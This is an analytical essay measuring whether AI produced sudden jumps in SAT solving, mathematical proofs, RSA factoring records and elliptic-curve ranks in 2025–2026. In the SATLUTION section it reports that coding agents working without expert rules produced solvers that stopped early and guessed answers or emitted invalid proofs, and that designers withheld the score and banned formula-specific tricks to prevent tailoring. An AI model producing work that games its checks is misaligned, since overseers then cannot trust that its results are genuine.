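By late 2026, AI systems were settling problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. It says that in any network of points joined by lines, with a simple class of exceptions, a set of loops can cover every line exactly twice. In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and produce behaviour impossible in a real fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving this problem. Weeks earlier, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a similar result for the simpler Euler equations. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reports that they confirmed that proof in Lean while the models'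 English explanation was still barely readable. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI drew on rumours of their work, which the company denies.

Exact checking does not fully explain these results. OpenAI prompted the model to divide work on the cycle double cover problem among up to 64 agents. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, describes using many agents together as a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references. This precaution would have been unnecessary if Lean had checked every attempt.

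### Why mathematics jumped and SAT did not

SAT solvers also search for proofs that a program can check. Three differences might explain why learning did so much more for human mathematics.

One is the millions of pages of text that people have written about mathematics. A language model can apply what it learns from them to a new problem. Howlett reports that the cycle double cover proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. The Navier–Stokes result also followed earlier human work, in which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked out a potential way to make the equations blow up. A SAT formula comes with no such literature. Its variables are only numbered, and variable 17 may stand for a wire in one formula and a lorry in the next.

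Mathematics also has structure that people can reuse. A lemma about prime numbers is still true in the next proof, and Lean users share a large library of such results, but a clause that a SAT solver learns is usually useless for an unrelated formula. The neural networks in the theorem prover Vampire show that structure can help without human-written text, though mostly on familiar collections of problems.

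The last difference is how much computation each step is worth. OpenAI prompted the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem, which with 64 agents is up to 512 hours of work. If each agent took one second per step, together they would take about 1.8 million steps, and a SAT solver gets through that many conflicts in three minutes. Slow steps are practical in a mathematical proof because each one does so much, but a long SAT proof may need many millions of tiny steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because even networks that run only once per formula have improved SAT solvers only a little.

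By the pigeonhole principle, 20 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 19 holes. Anyone can prove this by counting. Written as a SAT formula, it needs 380 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and nothing in the formula mentions pigeons or holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the kind of reasoning behind clause learning, the number of steps needed for a proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. The SAT Competition's proof format allows much shorter proofs, but to find one, the solver would have to detect that the formula encodes a pigeonhole problem.

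An experiment on problems of this kind could separate the explanations. Researchers would need a few hundred new theorems about finite objects, so that no model could have memorised the proofs. They would write each theorem in Lean with ordinary names, in Lean with random strings as names, and as a SAT formula with shuffled variables, then give the same AI system the same amount of computation on each version. If its results drop sharply when the names are replaced, it was relying on human text. If they hold up in the renamed Lean version but drop sharply on the SAT formulas, it was relying on the structure.

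Researchers could test how much the time per step matters by comparing the AI system with Kissat on the raw formulas, with time limits ranging from an hour to a month. If the AI system pulls ahead only when it has weeks, the time limits in SAT competitions have been too short for it to show an advantage.

A harder test would be to train a prover without any human mathematics, as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. AlphaGo Zero could produce its own practice games by playing itself, but a prover also needs worthwhile theorems to practise on, and AlphaProof's came from problems that people had written. If a prover that invented its own theorems caught up with the ones trained on human work, human text would turn out to be helpful but unnecessary in mathematics, as human games were in Go.

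## Solvers improved and written by language models

A language model can improve a SAT solver by rewriting its source code, without processing any formulas itself. A test program runs each new version on benchmark problems, and the results guide the next rewrite. Users run the finished solver without the language model.

MiniSat, for example, multiplies the weight of earlier conflicts by 0.95 whenever a new conflict occurs. A language model might change that number, or add a few lines of code that adjust it during the search. The solver would still guess about as quickly as before, so *c* in the break-even rule would stay close to 1, and almost any reduction in the search would save time. The rest of the solver would stay the same, so nobody would have to rebuild decades of engineering. If the main obstacles for deep learning were slow networks and competition from highly tuned solvers, rewriting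 solver code should bring much larger gains than learned guidance has.

Rewriting a solver can also introduce errors that make it give wrong answers, whereas bad guidance can only slow it down. Certificates are therefore even more important for rewritten solvers.

### How SATLUTION works

The clearest example is SATLUTION, which Yu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA and the University of Maryland presented in September 2025. They started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, four of them versions of Kissat. Two agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, then improved the code in repeated cycles:

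1. The planning agent studies the code and earlier results, and proposes changes.
2. The coding agent makes the changes and fixes any errors that stop the program from compiling.
3. The new solver runs on 115 very easy formulas, which exposes crashes and obvious mistakes.
4. It then runs on harder formulas with known answers, while separate programs check its solutions and proofs.
5. If it passes, it runs on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition. The planning agent gets the results, and a version that beats the current best replaces it.

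The last step used 800 processor nodes, enough to test two versions at once with one problem per node. It took 5,000 seconds, the competition's time limit.

Both agents used Claude models inside Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They followed written rules that covered the basics of SAT solving and required a certificate for every answer. The rules also banned running several solvers side by side and using tricks for particular formulas. After each cycle, the system added new rules based on what had gone wrong.

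The choice of score affected what the agents improved. In the early cycles, when the main score was the number of problems solved, they mostly made the solver better at unsatisfiable formulas. The team withheld PAR-2, the competition's score, until after cycle 33 so that the agents wouldn't tailor the solver to it. Once the agents had PAR-2, they turned to satisfiable formulas of medium and high difficulty, where faster solving lowers the score the most.

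### The lead over the 2025 winner

After 70 cycles, the team ran SATLUTION's best three versions on the 2025 competition problems, which the agents had not used. The three versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 problems. On the same machines, the competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. SATLUTION also had better PAR-2 scores than either, on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

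The 2024 and 2025 competitions may have shared a few problems, but far too few to explain a lead of 13. The 2024 set included 100 random problems from the anniversary collection (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024, *SAT Competition 2024*), and the 2025 set also took 100 from there. Two random samples of 100 from 5,355 problems would share only about two. The developers of the human-built solvers could also practise on the 2024 problems.

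Luck could explain some of the lead, since by the earlier estimate chance alone produces a lead of 13 or more problems about one time in 25. All three SATLUTION versions were at least ten problems ahead, which makes luck less likely, but they share much of their code, so they probably succeed and fail on many of the same problems. If the team chose these three versions after seeing their 2025 results, the lead is also somewhat inflated.

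We can convert SATLUTION's lead into years using the official results from Codel and colleagues. The winner's PAR-2 score implies that it spent about 176,000 seconds on the 327 problems it solved. From this we estimate that *b*, the number of extra problems solved with ten times as much time, is about 81. A lead of 13 problems means that SATLUTION's best version was about 10^(13/81) ≈ 1.45 times as fast as the winner. From 2012 to 2021, solvers got about 28% faster each year, so the lead equals about a year and a half of progress at that rate.

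Counting solved problems gives a similar answer. Winners solved about nine more problems each year on the museum's 2022 set, so the agents' lead there equals 1.4 years of progress. On the anniversary collection, winners gained about six problems per 400 each year, so the lead equals 2.1 years. The agents also started from 2024 solvers, so they had to match the past year's human progress before they could get ahead.

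This is a good result, but it falls far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a notable jump. At the same rate, a solver ten years ahead would solve about 87 more problems than the winner. The winner left only 66 unsolved and SATLUTION's best version left 53, whereas a solver that far ahead would have solved nearly all of them.

### What the agents changed

Many of the changes Yu and colleagues describe extend techniques people had already developed. For example, Kissat-MAB already used a bandit to switch between two ways of guessing, and SATLUTION added bandits to control several other parts of the solver.

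One of these parts was vivification, which shortens clauses by testing whether some of their alternatives are unnecessary. Shorter clauses can speed up a proof that a formula has no solution, but the extra testing can slow the search when a solution exists. A bandit algorithm can adjust the amount of testing during each run, based on how many alternatives the tests remove.

The agents also experimented with clause learning. A conflict can produce several clauses, depending on how far back the solver traces its cause. Most solvers learn one clause by a fixed rule. The agents had the solver work out several and keep the most promising, but comparing them took time and the overall gains were modest. They later used a bandit algorithm to decide how far back to trace.

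Other changes made the solver use less memory and added BreakID, the symmetry-breaking tool that came with one of the original five solvers. Nobody knows how much each change contributed. The agents' edits total 12,774 lines of C and C++, and Yu and colleagues say the parts are too entangled to test separately.

Yu and colleagues found that the agents planned programming tasks well but lacked the specialist knowledge to come up with good ideas about SAT, even though solver design, unlike a SAT formula, comes with plenty of text to learn from, including thirty years of papers and public code. In the later cycles, people chose the general direction and the agents carried it out.

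### Failures, and the need for expert rules

People did a lot of the work, although the paper's title calls the process autonomous. They wrote the correctness checks, the program that ran the benchmarks and the initial rules. When the agents worked without supervision, they often got stuck on wrong answers and memory errors, and people had to step in.

Even with the rules, 11 versions crashed on some of the 400 problems, four failed the correctness checks and nine were significantly slower. The system caught and dropped these versions.

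The agents did much worse in an early trial of 20 cycles without the initial rules. Seven cycles failed, and eight produced solvers that performed significantly worse. Some versions stopped the search early and guessed that the formula had a solution, while others no longer produced valid proofs. The agents also did poorly when they had only the rules they had written themselves.

The agents improved the solver quickly in the first five to ten cycles, partly by combining strengths of the original solvers, but later gains were smaller. The solver took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems, even though the agents were practising on those problems.

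Newer language models may need less help and suggest better changes. But progress is difficult partly because improvements to a solver are slow to measure. Testing one new version of SATLUTION took up to about 550 hours of processor time, although a computer can check a satisfying assignment in a fraction of a second. SATLUTION ran for 70 cycles, compared with the 29 million games whose results AlphaGo Zero could learn from.

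These tests are also noisy, so a single test can't reliably distinguish a change that lets the solver solve three more problems from a useless one. Running every test four times would halve the noise but use four times as much computing. So although solving a SAT formula meets Wei's conditions for easy training, improving a solver meets them much less well.

### AutoModSAT

AutoModSAT, another system from 2025, changes much less of the code at a time. Kissat and CaDiCaL are too long for many language models to process at once, so AutoModSAT's developers wrote a simpler CDCL solver made of separate modules. For each collection of problems, the system identifies the functions that seem most worth changing. A language model then writes several new versions of them, and the system keeps the best and repeats the process. It also varies the instructions to the model so that the versions aren't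 all alike.

AutoModSAT reportedly performed 40% better than the original solver it modified and 30% better than leading solvers. It also beat leading solvers whose settings had been tuned automatically, which is a fairer comparison because AutoModSAT adapts to each collection of problems too.

These percentages are not comparable with SATLUTION's lead, because AutoModSAT can specialise, while a SAT Competition entrant has to handle a mixture of unfamiliar problems. A large gain on one collection would not necessarily show up in the competition. Specialising is still useful to a company that solves the same kind of problem every day, and it fits the pattern in learned guidance, where networks did best on familiar kinds of problem.

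### The 2026 competition

The SAT Competition added separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in 2026. These entries had to follow the same technical rules as the others but were not eligible for the regular prizes. The deadline for submitting solvers was 26 April (SAT Competition, 2026), so the AI entries came at least seven months after SATLUTION.

In the regular categories, satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track with 276 problems solved. Mallob won the parallel track with 300, ahead of the runner-up's 282, according to SAtRes. AI entries couldn't win these prizes, so the wins don't show whether the human-built solvers were better than the AI entries.

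Mallob is at least a clear example of progress without AI. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) state in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that nobody used AI to tune it and that autonomous AIs wrote none of its code. The main addition was a way to chain together tools that simplify the formula. Mallob first runs the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma, which simplifies the formula after each round and looks for new symmetries that the simpler formula may reveal. Kissat then simplifies the formula further before the main search.

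The order in which Kissat and Satsuma run matters, because Kissat's variable elimination can keep Satsuma from finding symmetries. Working this out took specialist knowledge of how the two tools interact, the kind that SATLUTION's agents lacked.

An AI-tuned solver from Huawei and the Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the AI category for satisfiable formulas in the parallel track. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军*, describes a method much like SATLUTION's. Several agents use expert knowledge to help them edit a solver's entire code, and a computing cluster tests the results. The system also records which changes worked on which sets of problems, so it can reuse them and avoid repeating mistakes.

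机器之心 also says that AI-tuned solvers had to outperform the best non-AI solver to win an award, but the competition's published rules don't support this. SAT Competition promises an award to the best AI-tuned and AI-generated solver in each track, without requiring it to beat a non-AI solver. The general requirements in *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* don't mention such a condition either. If the condition did apply, the Huawei team beat every human-built solver on satisfiable formulas in that track.

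The outlet may have confused the AI categories with the Experimental Track, which is for solvers whose techniques can't yet produce certificates. Solvers in that track must outperform at least one of the top three main-track solvers to receive an award. The organisers could also have added a condition for AI entries after publishing the rules. Unless they confirm this, the award shows only that Huawei's solver was the best AI entry in its category.

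Neither 机器之心 nor SAtRes gives the number of problems that any AI entry solved, so these reports don't allow a direct comparison with the human-built winners, which solved 276 and 300. SAtRes claims that Mallob solved more problems than any other system, based on the 301 it solved in the 800-core track. If that claim covers the AI entries, none of them solved more than 301 problems in total. An AI entry could still have solved many more satisfiable formulas than its competitors, or been much faster on the problems it solved.

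A win on satisfiable formulas may also reflect a small lead. In the 2025 parallel track, the top three solvers in that category solved 171, 169 and 172 problems, as Codel and colleagues report. (The solver with 172 came third because the ranking uses PAR-2.)

### Why the gain was not larger

SATLUTION avoided two of the obstacles that people have suggested for neural networks. It didn't have to run a network during the search, and it started from the best existing solvers. It still ended up only about a year and a half of progress ahead of the 2025 winner, so these obstacles can't fully explain why SAT solving didn't suddenly improve.

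The result fits better with the idea that developers have already made most of the easy improvements. The agents improved quickly while they could combine existing solvers, then more slowly as they had to find improvements of their own. They also benefited from the same shared code as human entrants. The 2026 competition gave Armin Biere a special award because many winners were based on his open-source solvers, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026).

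The team's hardware restriction may also have limited the gain. The solver had to run on a single processor thread, which made the comparison with the main-track winners fair. But it also kept the agents from redesigning the solver for graphics processors, which might have produced a larger improvement.

The 13 extra problems solved and the 1.45-times speed-up are each worth about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate, so the solve count probably doesn't understate the improvement by much. SATLUTION might have made much larger gains on particular families of formulas, but detecting them would require separate results for each family.

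### Whether progress could become faster

SATLUTION's year and a half of progress is more impressive if it took only a few weeks. Yu and colleagues put the total cost of development at under $20,000. The language models cost $1,938, and the 90,000 hours of processor time would have cost $9,000 to $13,500 at Amazon's prices. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who built the system and guided the agents.

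A solver that runs 1.45 times as fast takes about 31% less time. The new version would save as much processor time as its development took once it had replaced about 290,000 hours of the old solver's work. That is about as much as 33 processors do in a year, and a large chip company could use far more. Learned guidance has to save at least as much time on each formula as the network takes to run, whereas the processor time spent developing a rewritten solver can be spread across all its users.

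If a team could make the same gain every few months, the slope of progress in SAT would change lastingly, which would count as a break. SATLUTION had diminishing returns, so running a system for more cycles is unlikely to be enough. Better language models might find new ideas, though, and larger computing clusters could test more of them.

Running SATLUTION's best version, the 2026 winners and the top AI entries on the same new problems each year could show whether AI has sped up progress. On a set like the museum's from 2022, if AI doubled the pace, solvers would gain about 18 problems a year instead of nine. It would take at least two such gains in a row to suggest a new trend, and SATLUTION provides at most one.

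## What each explanation predicts, tested on results of 2026

Each of the five explanations implies a forecast about where AI should bring sudden progress:

- If exact feedback protects conventional search, jumps should come where a program can check a final answer but can't easily judge a partial one. Fields with good partial feedback shouldn't see any.
- If training data was the obstacle, jumps should come once self-generated examples, or knowledge from human writing, cover a field. A field with plenty of either and no jump would count against this.
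- If decades of engineering left newcomers little room, jumps should come where few experts have worked.
- If progress follows hardware, a jump should come when the work moves to a new kind of processor.
- If solve counts hide jumps, running times should improve sharply before the counts do.

We can test these forecasts on three results from the second half of 2026. AI models refuted a famous conjecture about SAT, AI agents helped set two records for factoring large numbers, and AI-assisted searches raised a record in number theory that people had raised only once since 2006. A jump still means at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

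### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which no clause has more than three alternatives. Trying every setting of *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and researchers had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ. According to the hypothesis, such improvements have a limit, because for some number *c* greater than 1, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula in fewer than *c*ⁿ steps. Theorists used the hypothesis to derive limits on how fast many other problems can be solved, and they now have to reconsider those limits.

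OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, describes the algorithm. It counts the satisfying assignments of any formula whose clauses have a fixed maximum length. This also answers the SAT question, because a formula has a solution exactly when the count isn't zero. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is at most

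2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

for some constant *C*. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. The hypothesis ruled out exactly this. The proof checked in Lean has (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, which is slightly weaker but still enough. Neither bound settles whether P equals NP, because both grow faster than any polynomial.

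If *C* is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the new bound doesn't beat the older 1.31ⁿ until *n* is around 2⁵⁵⁰, a number with 166 digits. With 65,536 variables, log *n* is 16, so log log *n* and √(log *n*) are both 4 and cancel out. The bound is then 2ⁿ, the same as trying every setting.

The actual algorithm needs far larger formulas than that. Stefan Szeider, who also worked on the experiment that ran old SAT solvers on a new computer, calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. He reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper tries every setting on any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix does the same on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so on any formula that a computer could hold in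 memory, the algorithm is far slower than Kissat. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result.

So theory in this subject advanced sharply while practice did not change. The refutation doesn't even remove the known weaknesses of current solvers, such as the exponentially long proofs that clause learning needs for pigeonhole formulas.

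The result fits the forecast from feedback, because a finished proof is easy to check in Lean and a partial proof is hard to judge. It also fits the forecast from data, since mathematicians have written a great deal about SAT algorithms. But it counts against the idea that jumps come where few experts have worked, because complexity theorists had studied the problem for decades. It also counts against the forecast that running times improve first, because the theoretical bound improved dramatically while running times did not change.

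### From counting solutions to factoring

Other researchers soon applied the new counting method to factoring, the task of splitting a large number *N* into its prime factors. RSA encryption relies on this being hard. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, used part of the method to prove a new upper bound on the number of steps needed by algorithms that make no random choices. The best earlier bound was about *N*^(1/5) steps, and in the new one the exponent shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

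The algorithm counts the divisors of *N* that begin with given binary digits. If no suitable divisor begins with 101, it can rule out every candidate with that beginning at once and try another. Repeating this digit by digit leads to a factor. Rousseau wrote the note less than a day after the refutations appeared. Its Lean proof has about 35,000 lines, but a reader has to check only a 13-line statement to know what Lean has verified. The Lean proof of Anthropic's own refutation of the hypothesis has about 152,000 lines.

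A month later, Google's Cogentic, a system of several AI agents, proved a much stronger bound. Mathematicians write *L*[*a*] for running times of the form

exp(*k* × (ln *N*)^*a* × (ln ln *N*)^(1−*a*))

where *k* is a constant and a smaller *a* means slower growth. The best proven bound had been *L*[1/2] since 1992, and Cogentic lowered it to *L*[1/3], as Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports. Nobody had to do anything beyond writing the initial prompt.

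Again, nothing got faster in practice. The programs that set factoring records already seem to run in *L*[1/3] time, although the usual argument for this relies on unproven assumptions.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

The practical factoring records were broken for other reasons. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* reports that a French and American team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number from a public list of challenges, in 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two factors, so anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them.

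Neither record needed a new mathematical method. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that monitors attacks on RSA, calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break".

The software uses the number field sieve. Its basic principle is to find two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. Take *N* = 1,649:

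1. 41² is 1,681, which leaves a remainder of 32. 43² is 1,849, which leaves 200.
2. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder.
3. 41 × 43 itself leaves a remainder of 114. It follows that 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194.
4. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

To factor a number with hundreds of digits, the program must collect a huge number of remainders with only small prime factors, then find a combination whose product is a square. The collecting stage, called sieving, takes most of the time. It suits graphics processors much better than CDCL does, because candidates can be tested independently.

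Even so, the move to graphics processors came late. Paderborn University's program *cuda-mpqs* factors numbers entirely on graphics processors with a related method, and sieving takes 77–91% of its running time on a 100-digit number. It first factored a 512-bit number in July 2026, while ordinary computers were first used to factor one that size in 1999.

### Ahead of one trend and behind another

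Whether 896 bits is ahead of schedule depends on where the trend starts. Between 1999 and 2020 the record rose from 512 to 829 bits. But it had already reached 768 bits by the end of 2009, so it rose much more slowly in the second half of the period. Grace's figure of 5.5 digits a year, which covers the two decades up to 2013, provides a third baseline:

| Baseline | Bits gained per year | Expected record in September 2026 | Position of the 896-bit record |
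|---|---|---|---|
| From 512 bits in 1999 | 15.5 | 930 | 2 years behind |
| From 768 bits in 2009 | 6.0 | 868 | 4.7 years ahead |
| Grace's rate, applied from 2020 | 18.3 | 949 | 3 years behind |

The record is not ten years ahead of any of these baselines. The 862-bit number was about a year behind even the slowest trend, so the whole lead comes from the second record.

Bits could be the wrong unit, because each extra bit adds a different amount of work. A standard estimate for the number field sieve is that the work grows in proportion to

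exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this estimate, the 896-bit number took about 6.7 times as much work as the 829-bit one. If the trends are measured by the logarithm of the work, the new record is about four years ahead of the trend since 2009 and three years behind the trend since 1999. The result therefore depends much less on the unit than on the starting date.

It is hard to say which starting date is fairer. The team that reached 768 bits thought academics might well factor a 1,024-bit number within the following decade, which would have taken about a thousand times as much work. The record rose by only 61 bits in ten years. People may have spent less on records, in which case the slow decade is a poor guide to what was possible. AI Impacts notes that computing power grew ten-thousand-fold over the two decades Grace studied, and that nobody knows how much of the earlier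 rise was due to hardware.

The new records were cheap. Factoring the 829-bit number took 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years of work for a single processor core, and the 2020 team used tens of thousands of machines. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to about 1,100 graphics processors running at once. By the estimate above, the same job would have taken about 18,000 core-years on the 2020 team's processors. One graphics processor therefore did the work of about 600 cores, and it costs far less to rent than they do.

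This could be a sudden fall in cost that the record doesn't show, as the explanation about misleading measures would predict. But processors also got cheaper and faster between 2020 and 2026, and there is no good series of costs to compare with, so nobody can yet say how many years of usual progress the fall equals.

The hardware explanation got the timing right. The record had stood for six and a half years, then fell twice within weeks of people moving the software to graphics processors. But so far the explanation has been wrong about the size of the improvement. The feedback explanation correctly predicted no jump, because a factoring program always has a count of the useful remainders it has collected and a rough estimate of how many it needs, which makes partial progress easy to judge. However, it doesn't explain why the record fell when it did.

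A 1,024-bit record would change the conclusion about hardware. It would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, or some 900 GPU-years. With 10,000 graphics processors, that is about five weeks, though the stage after sieving is harder to divide among machines and could take longer. A record by the end of 2027 would be about 25 years ahead of the trend since 2009 and five years ahead of the trend since 1999. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, also found a more efficient way to factor 1,024-bit keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The 2,048-bit keys now in common use are still safe from this approach. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times harder than the current record.

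### Elliptic curves of record rank

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 17. Mathematicians are especially interested in solutions where *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions. Two such solutions are (−2, 3) and (−1, 4). The straight line through them meets the curve at a third solution, (4, 9), and repeating this kind of step gives infinitely many more. The curve's rank is 2 because two well-chosen starting points, but no fewer, are enough to produce all such solutions.

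Curves of high rank are very rare. In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found one with a rank of at least 28, and the record stood for 18 years until he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic announced curves of rank 30 and then 31, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude found them in days. By 19 November, people using AI had found three curves of rank 32 and thousands of rank 30 or 31.

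This looks at first like an enormous break from the trend. The record rose by one from 2006 to 2024. At that rate the next three steps would have taken 54 years, but they took about two, so the record is about 52 years ahead of its trend. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* also contrasts the AI search with the 18 years that people needed for their last step.

But a rate based on a single step is not much of a trend, and AI Impacts would probably not call this jump robust. Since rank rises in whole numbers, even one new step in 2026 would have put the record 16 years ahead. The jump is much smaller when measured against a longer period. Roland Martin and William McMillen reached 24 in 2000, and from then the record rose by about one every five years. At that rate, the three new steps put it about 12 years ahead, which is still a jump, but only just.

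Much of it came from searching more curves. Samuel Li, an engineer who studies number theory in his spare time, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹. All the new records use a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface into curves that are more likely than most to have high rank. The mathematician Andrej Dujella calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that a person built the object that makes the records possible. There has been some progress beyond Elkies's surface, which was the only useful one for decades. Since August, Li has found several others.

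Lewis Combes, who helped find a rank-32 curve, had half expected a new record every week after August because he thought Anthropic might have an unpublished method for reaching any rank, but the record has risen only once more. Blair Butler, who worked with him, thinks someone will need a new idea to find out whether ranks have a limit.

This case is harder to score than the others. A list of 32 independent solutions proves that the rank is at least 32. A search also gets partial feedback, because curves with unusually many solutions in a simplified arithmetic tend to have high rank, and a program can count those solutions quickly. The count is a useful but unreliable guide, somewhat like the quick random games in Go before 2015, so the feedback explanation doesn't clearly predict either outcome. The explanation about incumbents fits better, because few people had worked on the record and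 Elkies had a part in both of the last two human improvements. That left plenty of room for newcomers with more computing power.

### Scoring the explanations

The table compares each forecast with what happened in six cases. "Unclear" means the forecast fits either outcome or nobody has the figures to test it. "Fitted" marks a correct forecast of a result that was already known when the explanation appeared.

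| Explanation | Go | Speech | SAT | Factoring | Curve ranks | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Jump | Jump | No jump | No jump | Jump, from a sparse record | Jump in theory only |
| Feedback | Hit (fitted) | Hit (fitted) | Hit (fitted) | Hit | Unclear | Hit |
| Data | Hit (fitted) | Hit (fitted) | Unclear | Miss | Unclear | Hit |
| Incumbents | Miss | Miss | Hit (fitted) | Hit | Hit | Miss |
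| Hardware | Hit (fitted) | Hit (fitted) | Hit (fitted) | Miss | Unclear | Unclear |
| Measures | Unclear | Unclear | Miss | Unclear | Unclear | Miss |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Go counts as a jump if we use the estimate of 12 years, but not if we use the lower estimate of five. Speech counts because the error rate fell sharply after years of stagnation, though nobody has estimated that gain in years.

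The data forecast was wrong about factoring. The papers and code are public and language models have learned from them, yet the record stayed within five years of every trend. No network learned to factor numbers and the agents only rewrote software, which could be a reason not to count this as a miss. But SATLUTION's agents did the same kind of work with the same kind of knowledge, and they too came out only about a year and a half ahead. The result for SAT is unclear under this explanation because natural formulas are scarce, and generated ones, though plentiful, haven't helped networks much.

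Most of the explanations fit the results on Go, speech and SAT, but this is weak evidence for them, because people devised them to account for the contrast between deep learning's successes and SAT. The distinction between final and partial feedback came largely from comparing Go with chess after both results were known. Failures on the older cases are more informative, because an explanation should at least fit the results its supporters already knew. The explanation about incumbents fails on two of these cases, Go and speech.

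The 2026 results are a better but still imperfect test, because nobody wrote these forecasts down before September, and terms like "few experts" or "hard to judge" leave room to choose a reading that fits. Forecasts that nothing sudden will happen are also easy to get right, since in most fields nothing sudden happens in most years. The feedback and incumbents explanations' correct forecasts on factoring are of this kind. The feedback explanation's correct forecast on the Exponential Time Hypothesis is stronger evidence, because it predicts a jump that the incumbents explanation does not. But the data explanation also predicts that jump, so this case doesn't help us choose between feedback and data.

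### Forecasts for mixed-integer programming and hardware verification

Better evidence would come from fields where nobody knows the result yet. Mixed-integer programming is a good candidate because good measurements exist. Hardware verification, in which engineers try to prove that a chip design can never do something wrong, is another. The explanations imply different results:

| Explanation | Mixed-integer programming | Hardware verification |
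|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No jump, because solvers can already judge partial progress well | A jump in proving that a design is safe for ever, but not in checking a fixed number of steps |
| Data | A jump first at companies that solve similar problems every day | A jump where language models can read the design's source code |
| Incumbents | No jump in general-purpose solvers | A jump only for new kinds of design with few existing tools |
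| Hardware | A jump on problems where one huge linear program takes most of the time | No jump until the tools move to graphics processors |
| Measures | Much shorter running times before any clear rise in solve counts | The same |

A mixed-integer solver can measure its partial progress with the same limits it uses to drop branches. If the cheapest schedule it has found costs 105 and the limits show that no schedule can cost less than 100, that schedule is within 5% of the best. This is better partial feedback than a SAT solver gets, so a jump in performance on general problems would seriously undermine the feedback explanation.

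Koch and colleagues report that algorithms made these solvers 50 times faster in 20 years, and that algorithms and hardware together made them a thousand times faster. Algorithms therefore made them about seven times faster per decade, so a jump that put a solver ten years ahead would have to make it about seven times as fast as the trend on the same machine. If the comparison also includes better hardware, the solver would have to be about 32 times as fast.

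The hardware forecast is the most likely to succeed early, since linear programming solvers on graphics processors already compete with commercial ones. But for the forecast to be correct, the gain would have to extend to whole mixed-integer problems, not just the first linear program solved in each. The leading commercial solvers are closed-source, unlike Kissat, so a sudden gain from using AI agents to rewrite the best existing code would probably have to come from one of the vendors.

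Hardware verification can distinguish the explanations better because it includes two tasks with different feedback. One is checking whether a chip can go wrong within, say, 50 steps. Engineers encode this as a single large SAT formula, so solvers get the usual feedback from conflicts, and AI should bring steady gains at most.

The other task is to prove that the chip can never go wrong, however long it runs. Engineers usually do this by finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the error. Suppose a chip controls two traffic lights that must never both be green. "The lights are not both green" may fail as an invariant, because it allows a state where one light is green and the other is about to turn green. The chip may never reach that state, but the proof has to exclude it. Adding "when one light is green, the other's timer is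 off" to the invariant could be enough.

A SAT solver can check a proposed invariant exactly, and often quickly. When a guess fails, the solver returns an offending state, which helps but doesn't show how close the guess was. So if the feedback explanation is right, sudden gains are more likely for invariants than for formulas with a fixed number of steps. This forecast is less certain than the one for mixed-integer programming, because existing tools already make good use of the offending states.

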